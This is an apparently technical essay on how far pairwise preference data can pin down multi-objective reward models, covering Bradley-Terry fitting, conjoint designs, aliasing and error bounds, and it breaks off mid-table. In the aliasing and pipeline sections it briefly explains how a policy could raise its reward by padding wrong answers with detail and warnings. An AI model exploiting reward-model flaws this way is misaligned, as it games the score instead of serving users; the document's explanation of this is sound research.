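# Coverage limits of pairwise preference data for multi-objective reward models

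## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what coverage means

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and its developers train it so that the scores predict which responses people prefer. Reward models are a standard part of training chatbots. Annotators cannot judge every response a language model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores in place of the annotators. The *policy* is the model whose behaviour they train or select with those scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

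Most of the human judgements used to train reward models are pairwise comparisons, in which one annotator looks at two responses, usually to the same prompt, and picks the better one. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that a reward model compresses into a single number. Developers expect that number to balance all of these, often in combinations that no annotator saw. Coverage concerns whether a set of comparisons contains enough information for this.

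### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual reference point, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its developers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people. They then sampled four to nine responses to each prompt, which labelers from a team of about 40 contractors ranked. They split each ranking into all its possible pairs, so that nine responses gave 36 comparisons, and trained a reward model on these pairs. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The penalty is needed because a policy optimized too far for the score produces responses that score well but that people dislike.

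Developers still follow this recipe. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), they added a linear layer that outputs one number to a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained it on human comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a project that collected no new labels and instead trained its policy against another team's open reward model, with a penalty on length. When teams reuse a reward model in this way, any gap in the coverage of its comparisons affects every policy they train on its scores.

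Annotators could give marks out of ten instead of comparing pairs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons for using comparisons: they are simple, and they fit naturally into probability models of choice.

### From a score difference to a choice probability

The probability model that nearly everyone uses is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that the chance of an annotator picking response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

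P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is σ(1), or about 73%. A gap of 2 would make it 88%, and a gap of zero would make it 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the gap between the scores.

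Training runs the formula backwards. The developers know the choices and look for scores that make those choices probable, by minimising the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over all pairs. If the annotator did pick A in the example, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the annotator picked B, it is 1.31, and the training algorithm makes a larger correction, raising B's score relative to A's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes the whole exercise as "logistic regression on reward differences", and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

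*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator judges that value with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a logistic distribution. The paper also points out that reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than public chatbot leaderboards, which use the same model to rank whole systems. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 systems, more than 26,000 per system. In reward modelling, an annotator typically compares each response with only one other, once. N responses then yield N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model therefore cannot learn each response's score separately.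 It has to learn how the score depends on features that responses share, and apply that to responses nobody has compared.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by expressing the reward through the policy's own probabilities. The method relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula, so the choice of pairs limits it in the same way.

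### What one comparison can teach

The vocabulary for describing pairs comes from survey research. Health researchers learn what patients value by running choice experiments, in which a patient picks between two hypothetical treatments. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* is a protocol for one such survey. It lists 14 treatment attributes with two to five levels each, and patients see two treatment profiles at a time.

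The same terms apply to responses. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a common painkiller is safe alongside blood-pressure tablets. An *attribute* is a property on which the possible answers differ, such as accuracy, caution or length. A *level* is one of the values an attribute can take. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each attribute have two levels, so that an answer is wrong (0) or right (1), has no warning (0) or a warning (1), and is short (0) or long (1). A *profile* is one combination of levels, so (1, 1, 0) is a short, correct answer with a warning. An *objective* is an attribute that the policy is meant to improve or keep within bounds. Almost any developer would treat accuracy and caution as objectives, while length might be an objective or a nuisance.

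Suppose the true score is a weighted sum, with weight 2 on accuracy, 1 on caution and −0.5 on length. An annotator compares (1, 1, 0) with (0, 1, 1), a short correct answer with a long wrong one, both carrying a warning. Subtracting the second profile from the first gives the *feature difference*, (1, 0, −1). The score gap is 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the annotator picks the correct answer with 92% probability. Caution doesn't affect the gap because both answers carry a warning. If its weight were 50 instead of 1, the probability would still be 92%, so even a thousand annotators judging this pair would not reduce the uncertainty about that weight.

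When a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, each training step on a pair changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two responses' features. If both responses have the same value for a feature, that feature's weight doesn't change. A neural network's features overlap, so training on two equally cautious responses can still shift how it scores caution, but nothing in the pair makes that shift go in the right direction.

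Even the attributes that do differ between two responses vary together. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, two responses each explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering, and the other talks vaguely about light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first, which is both more precise and more formal, and the label does not record which of these properties decided the choice. Only other pairs, in which precision and formality do not vary together, could show which one did.

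### One score, several scores, or a weighted total

Reward models differ in how much of this structure they represent. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates models that output a single value from models that output several, and it helps to split the second group again.

The most common reward model design, used for Nemotron-Cascade, produces one overall score. Any trade-off between accuracy and caution is made inside the network, so developers can only find it by testing.

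A model can instead output one score per objective. It might score the painkiller answer high for accuracy and low for caution. Separate scores are easier to inspect, but they do not rank two answers when one is more accurate and the other more cautious.

To get a ranking, developers combine the separate scores using *objective weights*, which set how much each objective counts in the total. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a well-known model of this kind, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM gives a response 19 scores, for helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and so on, and a small extra network reads the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The network should put much of the weight on safety when a prompt invites unsafe answers, and very little when the prompt is a mathematics problem. *reward-lens*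 (2026), a paper on software for inspecting reward models, adds that no single direction can summarise what ArmoRM rewards, because the direction changes with the prompt.

Wang and colleagues used both pairwise comparisons and ratings to train ArmoRM. They started from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model, whose internal features pairwise comparisons had already shaped, and kept it frozen. On top of it they fitted the 19 scores to ratings that annotators or AI judges had given single responses on named objectives. They then used pairwise comparisons again to learn the weights. An overall choice between two responses provides evidence about the weighted total but does not identify which objective was responsible, so a developer who has only such choices needs further assumptions or data to obtain separate scores.

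### Two senses of coverage

A preference dataset can "cover" the relevant responses in two senses. *Combination coverage* is how many of the possible profiles appear in the data. *Directional coverage* is how well the feature differences spread over the directions in which the reward can vary. The painkiller example has eight profiles and, for a weighted-sum score, three directions. Two small datasets, each with many annotators per pair, show that a dataset can have either kind of coverage without the other.

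| Pairs in the dataset | Profiles that appear | Feature differences | Weights that the choices determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) against each of (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) | 4 of 8 | (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | accuracy, caution and length |
| A short answer against a long one, at each of the four combinations of accuracy and caution | 8 of 8 | (0,0,1), four times | length only |

The dataset that changes one attribute at a time determines all three weights, even though it misses half the profiles. The short-against-long dataset contains every profile, but it can't be used to tell whether annotators care if an answer is wrong. Real data can have a similar problem, because two responses written by the same policy to the same prompt will often be both right or both wrong and differ mainly in wording and length.

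The number of directions that comparisons must cover depends on what the developer assumes about the reward. Suppose a warning is worth more on a correct answer than on a wrong one. This is an *interaction*, a contribution that depends on two attributes jointly, and representing it requires a fourth feature, equal to 1 when an answer is both accurate and cautious and 0 otherwise. No such answer appears in the one-change-at-a-time dataset, so the fourth entry of every feature difference is zero. The dataset therefore has complete coverage if the reward is a weighted sum of the three *main effects*, the contributions that attributes make regardless of one another, but not if the reward also includes the interaction.

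There is a standard way to measure directional coverage. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take the feature difference d of each pair, form the matrix d dᵀ, and average these matrices over the n pairs in the dataset:

Σ = (1/n) × (sum over all pairs of d dᵀ)

For any direction v, vᵀΣv is the average squared difference between paired responses along v. Its minimum over unit vectors is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, reached in the direction about which the data provide the least information. This minimum is 1/3 for the three main effects in the one-change-at-a-time dataset, and zero in the short-against-long dataset.

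A direction can involve more than one attribute. If the more accurate answer in every pair is also the longer one, and caution is equal, every feature difference is (1, 0, 1). Weights of 2 on accuracy and 0 on length then predict the same choices as weights of 1 on each, with the more accurate answer chosen 88% of the time. Something similar happens in practice. Wang and colleagues found that most of their objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen to remove the correlation on a reference dataset. In effect, they decided that length should earn no credit of its own.

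Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extended the measure to reward models that are not weighted sums. Their version, *connectivity*, is low when two candidate score functions can nearly agree on every training comparison but disagree about the responses that matter at test time. For weighted sums, it reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. They also proved that, even with unlimited data and a correct Bradley–Terry model, training is guaranteed to recover the right choice probabilities only for the kinds of pairs that the dataset compares.

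They then computed it on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four, which contains general instruction-following responses. Two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to this test, and the models trained on them ranked 74% and 75% of the test pairs correctly. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, reached 78%. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs did best, at 82%. Those pairs had lower connectivity than SHP's but larger gaps between the scores of the paired responses. These figures are suggestive at most, because there were only four datasets and the test labels came from another reward model. They fit the theory that poor directional coverage hurts accuracy and that good coverage is not enough by itself.

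For a reward model with several objectives, combination coverage soon requires too many pairs to collect, because each added attribute multiplies the number of profiles. Directional coverage takes far fewer pairs, but scores for unseen profiles are then only as good as the assumption about how attributes combine. The policy does move beyond the profiles that annotators saw, because training searches for whatever the reward model scores highly.

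## Combinations of attribute levels, and the assumptions that reduce them

Suppose a developer rates every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, say accuracy, caution, detail, clarity and tone. Each attribute has five levels, so there are 5^5 = 3,125 possible combinations of levels, or profiles. In general, K attributes with L levels each give L^K profiles. Any two profiles can be compared, so there are 3,125 × 3,124 / 2 = 4,881,250 possible pairs.

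A developer does not need to collect all of those pairs. The number of different pairs needed depends on how many separate parameters determine the score, which can range from 5 to 3,124 depending on the developer's assumptions.

### Counting the free parameters

The most cautious option is a table with one score for every profile. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the developer can fix one score at zero, which leaves 3,124 free parameters (numbers that the data must determine). Every profile has to appear in the data, because the score of a profile that nobody compared doesn't affect the probability of any recorded choice. Linking all the profiles takes at least 3,124 different pairs. With enough annotators on each pair, 3,124 linking pairs are enough, because the gap between any two profiles is the sum of the gaps along the path that joins them.

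An additive score needs far less data because each level of each attribute contributes a fixed amount, whatever the levels of the other attributes. If level 0 contributes nothing, each attribute has four free parameters, one for each higher level. Five attributes then have 20 parameters, which 20 well-chosen pairs can determine.

Interactions account for the difference between the 20 parameters of a score without them and the 3,124 of the unrestricted table. An interaction between accuracy and detail takes 4 × 4 = 16 parameters, one for each combination of a non-zero level of accuracy with a non-zero level of detail. Five attributes form ten such pairs, so two-way interactions add 160 parameters and bring the total to 180. Three-way interactions add 640, four-way interactions 1,280, and the five-way interaction 1,024. The total is then 3,124, because a score with every possible interaction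 is equivalent to the unrestricted table. A developer who stops at two-way interactions assumes that the other 94% of the parameters are zero.

| | 5 attributes | 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 3,125 | 9,765,625 |
| Possible pairs | 4,881,250 | about 47.7 trillion |
| Parameters: one weight per attribute | 5 | 10 |
| Parameters: additive, a separate value for each level | 20 | 40 |
| Parameters: additive plus two-way interactions | 180 | 760 |
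| Parameters: unrestricted | 3,124 | 9,765,624 |

Going from five attributes to ten doubles the number of parameters in an additive model, roughly quadruples the number in a model with two-way interactions, and squares the number of profiles.

Using one weight per attribute gives the weighted sum from the painkiller example. When an attribute has more than two levels, this also assumes that every step on its scale is worth the same, which real choices can violate. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes a model of how users choose between responses whose accuracy is rated out of 10. In that model, a user with average tastes picks a response rated 10 over an otherwise identical one rated 7 only 57% of the time, but picks a 7 over a 3 in 73% of cases. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those percentages correspond to a score gap of 0.28 for the top three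 points and 0.99 for the four points below them. A point of accuracy is therefore worth roughly two and a half times as much in the lower range, so a single weight cannot fit both ranges.

### Conjoint analysis and fractional designs

Since the 1970s, market researchers have faced the same problem in measuring how much buyers value each feature of a product. They address it with *conjoint analysis*, a family of survey methods that split people's overall judgements of profiles into a contribution from each attribute level. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) traces conjoint analysis from mathematical psychology into marketing. Early surveys had people rate whole profiles one at a time. Researchers later moved towards *discrete choice experiments*, which came out of econometrics and marketing science and ask people to choose between profiles side by side. With two options, the usual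 analysis is again the Bradley–Terry model.

Most of these surveys use a *fractional factorial design*. The researcher shows a small, balanced subset of the profiles, in which each level appears equally often and is paired equally often with every level of the other attributes. The researcher then estimates each level's contribution and adds up the contributions to predict responses to the remaining profiles. These predictions are accurate only if the omitted interactions are negligible.

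*A Study of Patient Preferences*, on lung cancer treatment in western China, shows how much assuming an additive score can reduce the number of pairs. Six attributes with three levels and one with two gave 1,458 possible treatments and 1,062,153 possible pairs. An additive score for those attributes has 13 free parameters, and the researchers used 18 pairs. In *Willingness to provide informal care to older adults in Germany*, the researchers also wanted to estimate two-way interactions. Their five attributes with three levels gave 243 profiles and 50 free parameters, 10 for main effects and 40 for interactions. They used 54 pairs, split across six versions of the questionnaire so that each person answered only nine.

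*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to study preferences about AI, in a discrete choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. The attributes were 11 ethical principles, such as privacy, transparency and sustainability, each with two levels, listed or not listed. Each person made 11 choices between two imaginary AI systems, with four principles listed for each system. There are 330 ways to pick four principles out of 11, which gives 54,285 possible pairs of systems, but an additive score has only ten free parameters. It has ten rather than 11 because every system has exactly four principles, so adding the same amount to every principle's value changes no choice. Across the whole sample, people valued privacy, fairness and transparency most, and sustainability and solidarity relatively little.

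Carroll and colleagues would normally have used a fixed, balanced set of pairs, but there were too many principles and choices, so they drew the principles at random and checked afterwards that each had appeared about equally often. Many conjoint surveys now use random profiles by default. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes the typical procedure, in which the researcher randomises all the attributes of each profile together. Random profiles require more comparisons than a good fixed set for the same precision, but they are less likely to leave two effects impossible to separate.

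The problem is harder for reward models, which can have many more objectives than these surveys have attributes. Conjoint surveys tend to be small. Brauner's survey software allows at most six attributes with two to four levels each, because larger designs tire respondents and need a larger sample. ArmoRM has 19 objectives. With five levels each, they would give about 19 trillion profiles. An additive model would have 76 parameters, or 2,812 with two-way interactions.

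Survey researchers also write their own profiles, whereas a language model writes most response pairs, with whatever combination of attributes it happens to produce. In *Discrete choice experiments*, Reynolds, Popova and colleagues (2025) advise researchers who cannot fully control their materials to record the uncontrolled attributes and adjust for them in the analysis. This works unless an uncontrolled attribute always accompanies the one under study.

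### Aliasing

A balanced subset can still give wrong results when attributes interact. In the painkiller example, now with detail in place of length, an answer is wrong or right, brief or detailed, and with or without a warning. Suppose that to annotators, being right is worth 2 and warnings make no difference. Detail is worth 1 if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, since details about the wrong dose are no help.

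A researcher who can test only four of the eight profiles might use a standard half-fraction, in which an answer includes a warning exactly when it is both right and detailed, or neither. These four profiles are balanced because each attribute is present in two and absent from two, and any two attributes show each of their four combinations once.

| Right | Detailed | Warning | Shown to annotators | True score | Additive model's score |
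|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | −0.5 |

An additive model fits the four shown profiles exactly, with weights of 2.5 on accuracy, 0.5 on detail and 0.5 on warnings. The weight on warnings should be zero, because annotators do not care about warnings. The 0.5 comes entirely from the interaction between accuracy and detail. Adding annotators or pairing the same four profiles differently would not correct it.

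The model's errors appear in the profiles that nobody compared. Annotators are indifferent between a detailed wrong answer with a warning and a bare wrong answer, but the model scores the first one point higher and predicts that 73% of annotators would pick it. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding detail and warnings to wrong answers.

Statisticians call this *aliasing* or confounding. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handbook, gives the rule for this design. If each attribute is coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, the warning column in the four shown profiles is the product of the other two columns. An estimate of the warning's effect, c3, is therefore really an estimate of c3 + c12, where c12 is the interaction of the first two attributes. In the example, c3 is 0 and c12 is 0.25, so the estimate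 is 0.25. Going from −1 to +1 doubles that, which gives the spurious 0.5. The handbook calls the assumption that c12 is small "sparsity of effects".

Larger fractions cause less serious confounding. With six two-level attributes and 16 of the 64 profiles, the typical design confounds main effects only with three-way interactions, though it still confounds some two-way interactions with each other. In the painkiller example, one extra pair is enough to reveal the interaction if the researcher already suspects it. Annotators could compare two correct, detailed answers, one with a warning and one without. The additive model predicts that 62% will pick the one with the warning, but the true figure is 50%.

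Published surveys contain the same aliases. Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, asked 1,099 people in Germany about an AI system for detecting tax fraud. The system could satisfy or violate each of seven principles, which makes 128 possible profiles. Respondents rated eight of them from 1 to 7. In those eight profiles, the product of the explainability and accuracy columns is identical to the privacy column, and the product of the explainability and fairness columns is identical to the security column. If people value accuracy more when the system also explains its decisions, that appears in the analysis as a preference for privacy. Each of the seven main effects is aliased with three of the 21 two-way interactions.

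The largest group of respondents, 31% of the sample, gave the system that satisfied all seven principles an average rating of 6.34. The other seven systems each satisfied three principles, and their average ratings from this group ranged from 1.91 to 2.28. If the effects of the principles are additive, each principle adds about 1.07 points. A system that satisfies six principles would then get about 5.3, and one that satisfies none would get about −1.1, which is below the scale's minimum of 1. But the ratings are equally consistent with these respondents wanting every principle and disliking anything less, in which case a system that satisfies six might also get about 2.

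Nobody can settle this from the survey, because no respondent saw a system with four, five or six principles. The additive model's fit could not have revealed a problem either, because the model has eight parameters, counting the constant, and will fit any eight ratings perfectly.

Researchers rarely check for interactions. *The use of discrete choice experiments to inform health workforce policy* reviewed 27 studies and classed 24 of the designs as covering main effects only. The review calls this pragmatic but likely inaccurate, and gives the example of free transport, which may be worth more to a health worker in a rural post than in a town. Another review, *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, also found mostly main-effects designs and recommends including a limited number of interactions, chosen on theory and feasibility.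 Most of these studies could not have detected an interaction, so the popularity of main-effects designs is poor evidence that interactions are small.

The way a researcher pairs profiles can also make interactions impossible to detect. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, note that the number of comparisons grows exponentially with attributes and levels, and use a balanced design to keep it manageable. They studied computer monitors with five two-level attributes, using language models as stand-ins for customers. From the 32 possible monitors they selected 16 and paired each with its mirror image, the monitor with the opposite level on every attribute. The resulting 16 pairs include all 32 profiles. However, when levels are coded as +1 and −1, the product of any two attributes is the same in both monitors of a pair, because both signs flip. Every two-way interaction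 therefore cancels out of the feature differences, so it cannot distort the main effects, but it also cannot be detected from any number of choices between these pairs.

### Does exponential growth make coverage impossible?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) treat the exponential count as a limit on RLHF itself. In *Position*, they argue that no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, withstand adversarial or changed conditions, and remain computationally feasible all at once. By their analysis, the number of operations required for the first two grows as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the context, reaching about 10^15 at d = 50. Their bound concerns computation across many people and worst-case conditions, so it does not directly count comparisons, but one could make a parallel argument about coverage. Fifty yes-or-no attributes have 2^50 profiles, and comparisons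 can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so one could argue that the reward model must lack information about nearly all the responses it will score.

The argument holds for an unrestricted table, where a profile without comparisons can have any score, but not for a model in which different profiles share parameters. With 50 two-level attributes, an additive score has 50 parameters, two-way interactions bring the total to 1,275, and three-way interactions bring it to 20,875. If a developer rules out interactions above some fixed order k, the number of parameters for d two-level attributes grows roughly as d^k instead of 2^d. Sahoo and colleagues concede that their worst-case reasoning may be too pessimistic in particular settings, and they recommend research on structured representations that would reduce exponential growth to polynomial growth.

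Every practical reward model uses one neural network to score all responses, so it shares parameters across profiles. The number of profiles is therefore a poor guide to how many comparisons a developer needs. The number of parameters is a better guide, although noisy choices mean the developer needs many more judgements than parameters.

The developer gives up protection against a wrong structure. Unlike an unrestricted table, which assumes nothing about how attributes combine, an additive model can misrepresent how they combine even when it fits every comparison perfectly, as the painkiller example shows. A neural network is more flexible than an additive model but harder to check, because nobody writes down which interactions it includes. A network trained only on the four shown profiles could end up close to either of the last two columns of the table. Which one it resembles would depend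 on its pretraining and training procedure, because both columns fit the comparisons equally well.

Pretraining may help, because a language model's training text includes many complaints about answers that are long, confident and wrong, and these may influence its scores. But developers can't confirm this by testing on held-out comparisons if those come from the same four profiles, because both columns would pass. The test needs at least one pair that includes a profile from the other four.

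### Weights that change with the prompt

So far we have assumed that each attribute is worth the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM's weighting network because they considered fixed weights "too rigid", and there is evidence that people's priorities shift. In the choice model from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, the penalty for inaccuracy depends on a score that describes the prompt. A one-standard-deviation increase in that score multiplies the penalty by 0.58, which lowers a perfect response's win rate over one that scores 7 from 57% to 54%. Carroll and colleagues assigned each person to a medical, financial or educational setting, and found that the value people placed on ethical principles differed meaningfully between settings.

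If every kind of prompt has its own weights, the earlier counts apply to each kind separately. With five attributes at five levels and ten kinds of prompt, an additive score has 200 parameters instead of 20, a score with two-way interactions has 1,800, and an unrestricted one has 31,240. Even good directional coverage on medical questions would not help estimate the weights for programming questions.

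Prompts also have attributes. Six yes-or-no properties, such as whether the prompt is about health or whether the user is a child, define 64 kinds of prompt. Fitting the 20 additive parameters separately for each kind takes 64 × 20 = 1,280 parameters. The developer can again reduce this number by assuming that each prompt property shifts each of the 20 values by a fixed amount, which leaves 20 baseline values and 120 shifts, or 140 parameters. This assumption again leaves out interactions, such as a warning that matters much more when the prompt is about health *and* the user is a child.

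Several reward models build in a structure of this sort. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes one for Turkish legal text, with five quality dimensions and the formula

score = α₁(prompt) × r₁(response) + … + α₅(prompt) × r₅(response)

where each r is a quality score and each α is a weight. The developers trained both parts in the same way as ArmoRM's.

The reward model in *VRM* (2026) also infers its weights from the prompt, but it is trained partly on target weights. Where a dataset rates responses on several objectives, the developers standardise the preferred response's ratings and convert them into these targets. This assumes that the preferred response scores highest on the objectives the prompt called for. If the preferred answer to a mathematics question happens to be unusually polite as well as correct, the target puts weight on politeness.

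For any one prompt, a formula like the one in *Mecellem Models* is still a weighted sum of the quality scores. It can represent an interaction, such as detail that counts only in correct answers, only if one of the scores already includes it. A helpfulness score could include this interaction if raters had marked down detailed wrong answers and the training data contained enough of them.

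## How estimation error depends on dimension and on the spread of the data

The number of noisy judgements a developer needs depends on both the number of parameters and how the paired responses differ. The same dataset can give a precise estimate of one direction of the reward and almost no information about another.

### A bound for weighted sums

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of d features, with weights θ*. Annotators make n choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the developer finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the usual loss. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

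‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the risk the developer is willing to accept of an unlucky sample, such as 0.05, and C is a factor that does not depend on d or n. The matrix Σ, which measures directional coverage, is the average of x xᵀ over the n pairs, where x is a pair's feature difference. The norm ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv) is a measure of length that depends on the data through Σ.

If v is the error in the weights, vᵀx is the error in the predicted score gap for a pair, so ‖v‖_Σ is the root-mean-square error in the score gaps over the pairs in the dataset. A value of 0.2 means the predicted gaps are typically off by about 0.2, enough to predict a choice probability of 55% when the true probability is 50%.

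To keep the error below some ε, the developer can rearrange the bound:

n ≥ C² × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

At δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3, so for any sizeable d the required number of comparisons grows in proportion to d. Halving ε requires four times as many comparisons.

A rough calculation shows why the error depends on d. A comparison in which the annotator picks the first response with probability p adds p(1 − p) x xᵀ to the *information matrix*, which summarises how precisely the comparisons determine each direction of the reward. With plenty of data, the inverse of this matrix is approximately the covariance matrix of the errors in the weights. When every choice is close to 50:50, p(1 − p) is about 1/4, so the information matrix is about nΣ/4 and the errors have covariance of about (4/n)Σ⁻¹. The expected squared error in the Σ norm is then about the trace of Σ × (4/n)Σ⁻¹, which is 4d/n,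 or 4/n for each of the d directions.

With five attributes at five levels and a target error of 0.2, an additive score (20 parameters) needs about 2,000 comparisons. Adding two-way interactions (180 parameters in total) raises this to about 18,000, and the unrestricted table (3,124 parameters) needs about 312,000. These are best-case figures, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4.

Lopsided choices carry less information, and C conceals how much this can matter. In the full version of the bound, γ²n replaces n, where

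γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

L is the greatest length a feature vector can have, and B is the greatest length allowed for the weight vector. γ equals p(1 − p) for a pair whose score gap is LB. It is 0.197 when LB is 1 and 0.0066 when LB is 5, so the bound requires nearly 900 times as many comparisons when LB is 5. The number actually needed is usually lower, because the proof treats every pair as if its score gap were LB.

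These results give only an *upper bound* on the error. They guarantee that the standard method does at least this well, but a better method might need fewer comparisons. Ruling that out would take a *lower bound*, which holds for every method. Zhu and colleagues state, without writing out the proof, that a matching lower bound follows from an earlier argument about items with separate scores. They do prove a lower bound for a related quantity, the reward that a policy loses by relying on the data. For every method of choosing the policy, there are problems on which this loss is at least of order Λ√(d/n), where Λ is larger when the data cover the best policy's responses less well.

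### Errors that the norm hides

The Σ norm gives less weight to errors in directions along which the paired responses rarely differ. If an eigenvector of Σ has eigenvalue s, an error of size e in that direction adds s × e² to the squared norm. A total error of 0.2 in the Σ norm therefore allows an error of up to 0.2/√s in that direction. If s is 0.01, the weights could be off by 2 in that direction.

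If s is zero, the data place no limit on the error. Zhu and colleagues handle this case by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ and assuming that the weight vector has length at most B. Along a direction with a zero eigenvalue, their bound limits the error only to a multiple of B, which the developer assumed before collecting any data. They also give an example with four possible responses in which a policy based on such estimates does badly at any sample size.

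Small eigenvalues arise whenever attributes vary together. Suppose the paired responses differ in accuracy and detail, and that the developer has standardised both differences, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. If their correlation is ρ, then

Σ = [1, ρ; ρ, 1]

with one row before the semicolon and one after. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, which corresponds to the sum of the two weights, and (1, −1)/√2, which corresponds to the contrast between them. Multiplying out gives eigenvalues of 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. From the covariance (4/n)Σ⁻¹, the variance of the estimate along each eigenvector is 4/n divided by its eigenvalue. For equal precision, the contrast therefore needs (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as many comparisons as the sum.

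| Correlation ρ | Eigenvalue for the sum | Eigenvalue for the contrast | Comparisons for the contrast, relative to the sum | Comparisons for one weight, relative to ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 199 | 50 |

At ρ = 0.9, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 210 comparisons along the sum and 4,000 along the contrast. The developer can therefore learn from relatively few comparisons that annotators like answers that are both accurate and detailed, but needs many more to estimate how much of this preference is due to accuracy. That estimate matters when a policy can add detail without adding accuracy, because the policy's reward then depends on the separate weight given to detail.

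The imbalance grows with the number of objectives. If ten standardised attributes all have pairwise correlation 0.9, Σ has one eigenvalue of 9.1, which corresponds to general quality, and nine of 0.1, which correspond to trade-offs between the attributes. Estimating each trade-off as precisely as general quality then takes 91 times as many comparisons.

### High accuracy with the wrong weights

Held-out comparisons from the same source as the training pairs tend to miss errors in poorly covered directions, because the test pairs rarely differ in those directions either.

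*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives a case where this is easy to calculate. Two attributes, such as truthfulness and instruction-following, have normally distributed differences with correlation ρ. The true reward is α × truthfulness + (1 − α) × instruction-following. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and α is 0.8, but a reward model swaps the weights, putting 0.2 on truthfulness and 0.8 on instruction-following.

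The rewards with the true and reversed weights rank 91% of pairs the same way, but would agree on only 66% if the attributes were uncorrelated. The 9% of pairs they rank differently have small score gaps, on which annotators are nearly evenly split, so noisy labels make the two rewards even harder to distinguish. If annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the true weights predict 67.3% of held-out choices correctly and the reversed weights predict 66.6%. A developer would need more than 6,000 test pairs to tell the two apart reliably.

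When one response is one point more truthful and the other is one point better at following instructions, 65% of annotators pick the truthful response under the true weights, whereas the reversed model predicts that 35% will.

### Predicting choices against recovering weights

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) treats prediction and weight recovery as separate aims. It considers weighted sums whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. In *passive* sampling, the pairs come from a distribution the developer does not control. In *active* sampling, the developer chooses each pair after seeing the earlier answers. Without noise, an annotator always picks the response with the higher true score.

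The table lists their results, including some from earlier work. For prediction, ε is the fraction of pairs on which the learned reward disagrees with the true one. For recovery, ε is the distance between the learned and true weights. The counts leave out constant factors.

| Aim | Sampling | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
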